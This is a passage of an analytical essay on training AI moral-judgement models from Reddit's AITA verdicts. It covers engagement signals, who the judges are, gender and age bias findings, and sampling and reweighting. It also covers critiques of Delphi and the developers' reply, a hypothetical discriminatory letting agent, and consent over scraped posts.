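Replies are an especially doubtful signal of acceptance, yet Gerard and Volkova's training method counts them as one. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with what the site showed them in late 2024. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) explains that the feed tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but seemed to have a large influence on the ranking, and people often replied to posts that angered them. X's former head of product says the company has since reduced the problem by favouring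 posts from friends.

Likes and shares are also imperfect. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of more than a million posts that linked to petitions. Outraged posts were more likely to go viral but were not associated with more signatures.

These studies concern feeds on other platforms, so the size of the effect on AITA is unknown. Taking every post from an archive would avoid the ranking program's selection, but it would not undo the effect of attention on what people write. An earlier study by Brady and colleagues, described in the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* (2021), found that people whose outrage earned likes and shares went on to express more of it. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) cites evidence that moral language grew faster on Twitter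 and Reddit than in traditional media between 2012 and 2023. Two datasets collected from the same forum ten years apart could therefore differ in how harshly people write even if their values have stayed the same.

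## Whose judgements are collected and what authority they have

Even a perfect record of AITA's verdicts would describe only the views of the people who judge there. Representativeness is how closely the people who supply the judgements match the people whose values are at stake. It matters most when the judgements guide a machine that affects people who have never used the forum. A representative sample would still not settle the harder question of whether a majority's opinion has any authority over what is right.

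### Who judges on AITA

Figures for Reddit as a whole do not describe AITA's users well. *Modeling the boundaries of social norms online* (De Candia, 2021), a master's thesis on the forum, cites an estimate that 63.2 per cent of Reddit's users are men. But Vice reports a survey of AITA's subscribers in which 63 per cent identified as female and just under 70 per cent had never married. Vice contrasts these readers with the people Western societies have usually asked for moral guidance, such as American Catholic priests, whose average age is 63. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, AITA's users are disproportionately aged 18 to 29.

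Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, inferred the age and gender of AITA users from their posts. Users often introduce themselves with a tag such as "29F", for a woman of 29, and the researchers searched 456,200 posts from 2014 to 2022 for these tags. The "m" in "I'm 24" made a simple search pattern classify the writer as a man of 24, so they kept only the details that a language model had also extracted. This gave them both age and gender for 105,376 users, of whom 69 per cent were women and half were born between 1994 and 2002.

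These users are only about 4 per cent of the 2.4 million people who posted or commented. About 70 per cent of that larger group only commented on other people's posts, and the method can't detect their age or gender because it relies on what people write in their own posts. Hou and colleagues found 126,716 verdicts by commenters who had given these details in a post, and women wrote 81 per cent of them.

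### Judging people like oneself

De Candia found that AITA users judge male authors more harshly than female authors. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found a smaller gap on two relationship forums, where 33 and 35 per cent of the judgements of men were negative, compared with 27 per cent for women on both. Researchers disagree about why men fare worse. Readers might be prejudiced against men, or men might post about worse behaviour.

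Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, tried to separate the two explanations. In their 33,421 AITA posts, the odds of a negative verdict were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. They then paired men's stories with women's stories that had similar embeddings, covered the same general topic and were written by people no more than five years apart in age. A model trained to predict the writer's gender also had to give similar predictions for both stories. During training they randomly swapped words such as "wife" and "husband" so that the model couldn't rely on them.

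Among the closest pairs, the difference between men and women was small and not statistically significant. A looser limit on similarity gave 699 pairs, in which men received a negative verdict 6 percentage points more often. Betti and colleagues suspected that some of these pairs were bad matches, so they had raters check 100 of them. The raters considered 63 similar. The gap was 3 points in those pairs and 30 in the rest. Much of the original difference therefore seems to come from what men and women post about, although men still received negative verdicts more often in stories about friendship and relationships.

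The paper's title overstates this result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the similar pairs runs from −10 to 16 points, so the data are compatible with either a fairly large bias against men or a bias in their favour.

Hou and colleagues found that commenters were 3.18 points more likely to clear an author of their own gender, after allowing for topic, length and other differences. The effect rose to 5.4 points when the commenter shared the author's gender but not that of the other person in the quarrel. Age had a similar but weaker effect. Commenters were about 1 point more likely to clear the author each time the ratio between their ages shrank by a factor of 1.5. By that measure, a commenter of 54 is about 2 points less likely to clear an author of 24 than another 24-year-old is. These findings are correlations, though from a large sample.

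The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If 81 per cent of judges are women, a woman's story gets 81 per cent of its verdicts from her own gender, while a man's gets 19 per cent from his. Multiplying that 62-point difference by 3.18 gives women an advantage of about 2 points, even if men and women favour their own gender equally. Betti and colleagues' test was too small to detect an effect of that size.

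Results for age are less consistent. De Candia's thesis reports harsher judgements of authors aged 21 to 70. Betti and colleagues also say earlier studies found that older authors are judged more harshly, but according to a later summary of De Candia's published work, younger authors are.

Judgements also vary with the topic and the commenter's own interests. De Candia, cited in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), found that posts about politics, racism or gender were the most controversial, and that the other forums a person had used helped to predict their judgements. Xi and Singh's *Morality in The Mundane* found related differences in the wording of 3.7 million comments. Women who posted about work or safety received more remarks about appearance. Commenters who mostly used gaming or science forums wrote more words of obligation, such as "should" and "must", while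 those who preferred art wrote more about worry and concern. Xi and Singh studied the reasons people gave, so these results don't show that gamers reach different verdicts. The comparisons by gender are also uneven, because only about 10 per cent of the authors in their data were men.

### Whose views the datasets match

AITA's users mention their age and gender but seldom their nationality, religion or education, so researchers have to ask people about these directly. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this in *NLPositionality* through LabintheWild, a website where people volunteer for studies to learn about themselves. In this study, volunteers could compare their answers with those of an AI system and of people like them. The researchers collected ratings from 1,096 people in 87 countries across two tasks.

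For the moral task, 612 people rated the acceptability of 300 situations from *Social Chemistry 101*, the collection of rules of thumb that supplied most of Delphi's training data. Groups differed on some situations. For example, women rated "telling a woman what to do" −1.33 on average, which counts as bad, while men rated it −0.38, which counts as okay. Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each situation and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels, Delphi's answers and GPT-4's answers.

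| Where people had lived longest | Ratings | *Social Chemistry 101* | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

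Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and both models match Western, white, college-educated and younger people best. Native English speakers matched *Social Chemistry 101* at 0.76, compared with 0.62 for other people. Non-binary people matched the dataset and both models less well than men or women did. The researchers suggest that datasets tend to reflect the people who labelled them, since the workers behind *Social Chemistry 101* were mostly white, college-educated American women. Age fits that explanation less well, because most of the workers were in their thirties but the dataset matched people in their twenties best (0.74, compared with 0.66 for people in their thirties).

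The table is weaker evidence about countries than it looks, because some of the groups are tiny. The average participant rated about 18 situations, so the 281 Latin American ratings probably came from around 15 people. That is less than one rating per situation, compared with about 28 for English-speaking countries. An average of few ratings is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. If a group's true correlation with the dataset is *r*, and any two of its members correlate at ρ, then *k* ratings per situation give an expected correlation of

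*r* × √(*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)).

If *r* is 0.77 and ρ is 0.5, the result is 0.76 with 28 ratings per situation and 0.54 with one. A group that agreed with the dataset as much as English speakers do could therefore get the score listed for African and Islamic countries simply because fewer of its members took part.

The same correction makes the result for Confucian countries more surprising. With fewer than two ratings per situation, people from those countries matched the dataset almost as well as English speakers did, so their underlying agreement with it may be closer. One possible reason is that volunteers who judge English sentences on an American research site are unlikely to be typical of their countries. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that the sample also leaves out everyone without internet access.

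Evidence from languages other than English is scarce. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in language research. Only 33 stated which language they used, and about three quarters of those used English. Just four of the 92 dealt with more than one language. The Hokkaido group's Japanese programs are an exception, but the group's raters were too few and too similar to represent Japan.

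Acceptance signals may not mean the same thing everywhere either. Kenntemich's *Navigating Digital Norms* compared Reddit users from different countries and found fewer negative comments and downvotes from places where people tend to punish bad behaviour by avoiding the offender. In such a community, silence might signal disapproval. A program that learned from votes would miss this disapproval, and one that treated every surviving post as accepted would mistake it for acceptance.

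### Reweighting and separate models

The standard correction for an unrepresentative sample is reweighting. Each person's vote counts in proportion to

*w* = share of the group in the population / share of the group in the sample.

If women cast 81 of 100 verdicts but make up half the population, each woman's verdict gets a weight of 0.62 and each man's a weight of 2.63. Unequal weights make the result less precise. By the usual measure, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², the 100 reweighted verdicts contain about as much information as 62 equally weighted ones.

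The correction may also change very little. Reweighting the judges of a man's story in this way raises the share who are men from 19 to 50 per cent. A shared gender adds 3.18 percentage points to the chance of a favourable verdict, so the reweighting raises the share of verdicts in his favour by about 1 percentage point. Men and women may also differ in how severe they are in general, which would change the figure, but the surplus of women on AITA seems unlikely to distort most verdicts much.

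Other imbalances could matter a lot more, and they are harder to correct. Researchers can weight only by characteristics they know, and for most commenters they know none. They also have to assume that the members of a group who use the forum judge like those who don't. A devout grandmother who regularly uses AITA, for example, may judge more like its other users than like the rest of her congregation.

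Reweighting is unreliable when a group barely appears in the data. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the population but supplies only one verdict in a sample of 1,000. That verdict gets a weight of 100, so one person's judgement represents the whole group, and the full sample gives an estimate only about as precise as 92 equally weighted verdicts would. If the group supplied no verdicts, no weight could represent it.

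Modelling each community separately avoids averaging everyone's opinions together. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, measured norms in 13 Reddit communities about gender, politics, science and finance, and found that norms differ even between closely related communities. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* models individual AITA commenters. Santy and colleagues also defend specialised systems, arguing that inclusive technology doesn't have to mean one model that works for everyone.

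But a separate model needs even more text from the group than reweighting does, because it can't use evidence from people outside the group. Somebody also has to decide which community's model applies. When a landlord and a tenant belong to different communities, two accurate models may just reproduce their disagreement.

To include people who write little online, researchers have to ask them directly, as Santy and colleagues did on a small scale, but this brings back the cost that harvesting was meant to avoid. It also works only if the questions suit the people being asked. Nautilus notes that AITA's format may be less suited to societies that stress harmony and duty to parents, so translating its stories and collecting new verdicts could still miss the conflicts that people there care about.

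### The case against learning ethics from text

Some critics object to the whole project and would not be satisfied by better sampling. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) extend their earlier criticism of Delphi to any system that learns to issue moral judgements from text. They call such systems unsafe however accurate they are.

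Talat and colleagues argue in part that the task is not defined well enough for anyone to succeed at it. A good model of moral judgement would need a representative sample of all the situations that call for moral judgement, and they see no way to determine what that sample would contain. There is no full list of moral situations to compare a sample with, as pollsters can compare a sample of people with a census.

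The model also learns from descriptions, which leave out much of what matters. A reader can't tell from the phrase "stealing a ball while playing baseball" who took the ball, or whether the players were joking. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they acted out a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. So even a careful reader may judge a situation differently from a description than they would if they were there.

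Many of Delphi's judgements are not moral ones. Its answer for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", but doing so is unwise, not immoral. Its answer for drinking coffee was "you shouldn't" both if one is Mormon and if one is pregnant, although the first is a religious rule and the second is medical advice. These meanings are easy to confuse in English, where "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what the speaker wants, what would help them to pass, or what the rules require.

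Talat and colleagues' most developed objection is to averaging people's moral judgements. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. This worked because the ox had an actual weight, so the guessers' errors could cancel out. Moral questions may have no such correct answer, and even if they do, people's errors may all be in the same direction. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe and is the majority view in some places. Averaging opinions there would make the prejudice look like a moral finding.

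Opinion also changes, often because a minority refuses to accept it. Talat and colleagues point to slavery and the treatment of gay people, which many once thought justified. An accurate model of judgements at the time would have reproduced the majority's view, not that of the people who turned out to be right. Talat and colleagues call deriving norms from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because the majority rules but nobody can argue with it or vote again.

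They add that nobody is accountable for the model's verdicts. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw their own judgement, but once a model combines it with thousands of others and applies them to a new case, the worker doesn't know about the new verdict and can't control it. The developers, meanwhile, can present that verdict as the crowd's view.

### The reply from Delphi's developers

Jiang and colleagues' 2025 paper answers several of these points, some only indirectly. On non-moral labels, they cite work in moral psychology holding that there is no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions, so they deliberately include both. This is a reasonable defence of "it's rude", but it doesn't cover the soy milk example, which breaks no convention.

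On context, they can point out that Delphi changes its answer when the description changes, as it does with the bear. This shows that the method is not limited to short phrases. But a fuller description helps only if somebody thinks to mention the relevant circumstances, and a person who wants a favourable answer may leave out the awkward ones.

Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from many people's judgements leaves less of the choice of values to designers, who would otherwise have to decide which principles to consider. They also cite evidence that intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, and that moral systems around the world have important similarities. If so, an American sample would be a fair guide to much of ordinary morality. *NLPositionality* gives this some support, since every group's ratings correlated positively with the dataset's.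 The support is weaker for divisive cases, and Jiang and colleagues themselves say that Delphi reflects the views of a limited part of the American population.

Delphi-Hybrid adds rules from above to correct prejudices that a crowd shares. This is a good answer to the charge that a learning system must accept whatever the majority thinks, but it weakens part of the previous argument because it relies on the designers' judgement. They chose Bernard Gert's principles over another philosopher's, wrote the program that applies them and decided how to weigh them against Delphi's predictions. Learning from examples reduces the designers' discretion in easy cases, where it matters least, but the system still depends on them to notice when the crowd is wrong.

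The developers' last defence is that Delphi only describes moral judgements, which Talat and colleagues consider impossible for a system that issues them. That objection goes too far, because a system can predict how people would judge an unfamiliar case without endorsing their judgement, just as a pollster can predict that voters will reject a tax without opposing it. Part of the problem is Delphi's wording. The developers could have had it say "Most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong", which is a description, instead of "it's wrong".

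The confusion extends well beyond Delphi. Vida and colleagues found that 61 of the 92 papers they reviewed never defined their moral terms. Fifty-nine papers mentioned a psychological framework, usually moral foundations theory. Only 26 mentioned an ethical theory, and 16 of those went into any detail. Seventeen mentioned neither. They also list eleven papers that they think present themselves as descriptive or applied work but make normative judgements, including the *Scruples*, ETHICS and *Social Chemistry 101* papers.

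They recommend that researchers define their terms and state which ethical theory a system relies on. Defining terms would take little effort and help a lot. Stating the theory would give critics something definite to argue with, but it would solve less than it appears to, because philosophers disagree about ethical theories at least as much as forum readers disagree about the cases they judge.

### When a system acts on the prediction

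Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to choose tenants in a town where prejudice against Roma people is widespread. Before rejecting an applicant for being Roma, the agent consults a judge model trained on local opinion, which correctly predicts that most residents would find the rejection acceptable. The prediction is a useful description of local opinion, which a campaigner against discrimination might want to know. But the agent relies on it to reject the applicant, and a more accurate model would only make the agent reject Roma applicants more reliably.

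The defence that Delphi merely describes people's moral judgements doesn't help when its output guides an agent. Philosophers call the gap between facts and obligations the is–ought problem, and crossing it takes an added principle such as "do what most people approve of". Delphi doesn't contain that principle, so whoever connects it to an agent supplies the principle and is responsible for it. Researchers did this in the text games and story-writing experiments, where the stakes were low.

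Letting the model forbid actions but never authorise them is an improvement. The agency's agent would then need some other reason to reject the family, and a wrong prediction would usually only stop something harmless. But vetoes based on majority opinion do the most harm to people whose harmless habits the majority dislikes. For example, a model trained on the opinions of 1950 would have stopped an agent from booking a double room for two men.

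Still, following common opinion is sometimes reasonable. Whether it is rude to eat with the left hand in India depends largely on what people in India think. The same goes for how loudly a robot may vacuum, or how soon a guest should leave. Collected opinion is close to being the standard for conventions like these, and an agent that ignored it would annoy people. But opinion is at most weak evidence about who deserves a home. The line between conventions and moral questions of that kind may be as blurred as Jiang and colleagues say, but an agent needs some version of it to know when common opinion should settle the matter, and the Norm Bank doesn't mark it.

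Talat and colleagues would prefer machines to make no moral judgements. They compare AI to a car, which can have seat belts without understanding ethics, and they want developers to build in specific protections and leave decisions to people. This is plainly better for the letting agency, because a fixed rule against ethnic discrimination is easy to state and a rejected applicant can appeal to a named person. In Europe, data protection law already gives people some right to challenge automated decisions about them.

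The seat belt comparison works less well for an agent that carries out open-ended requests, because developers can't build a safeguard for every situation in advance. Such an agent will act on some view of what is acceptable, even if its developers never wrote one down. Predicting people's opinions could help it recognise when to stop and ask. This use keeps most of what Talat and colleagues want to protect, since a person still decides and others can still object. But it requires the model to be good at detecting disagreement, which is where current language models are least like people.

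### Permission to use the posts

The people who wrote the judgements have had little say in how their words are used. Santy and colleagues' volunteers gave informed consent before rating anything, but AITA's users were answering a stranger's question about a quarrel, and most probably never imagined that their verdicts would train a machine. Talat and colleagues observe that collecting people's opinions can count as research on human subjects, which normally requires an ethics board's approval, while work on existing text often avoids that step.

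Public posts can also reveal more when researchers combine them. A woman who writes "29F" does so to explain one story. To study bias among judges, Hou and colleagues matched such details to comments the same accounts had left elsewhere on the forum. This valuable research relied on a database of the ages and genders of more than 100,000 people who had not agreed to be in it. Many users protect themselves by opening an account for a single post. Others delete what they wrote, but an archive may already hold a copy.

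For years that archive was usually Pushshift, which supplied the posts for *Scruples*, De Candia's thesis and Hou and colleagues' study. De Candia's copy held 652 million posts and 6.6 billion comments from across Reddit. Reddit restricted Pushshift's access in 2023. Researchers can still gather smaller samples, as the AITA datasets from 2024 and 2025 show, but a large study of who judges whom must now rely on old data. Hou and colleagues' paper, for example, appeared in October 2026, but its posts end in 2022.

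Reddit now sells access to its data, and has licensed it to Google and OpenAI. It has also sued AI companies, accusing them of taking posts without permission, including Anthropic in June 2025 and the search company Perplexity in October 2025. These disputes concern what AI companies owe Reddit. A licence from Reddit can make the copying lawful, but it doesn't show that the person who asked about a quarrel, or the strangers who answered, agreed to their posts being used to teach a machine moral judgement.
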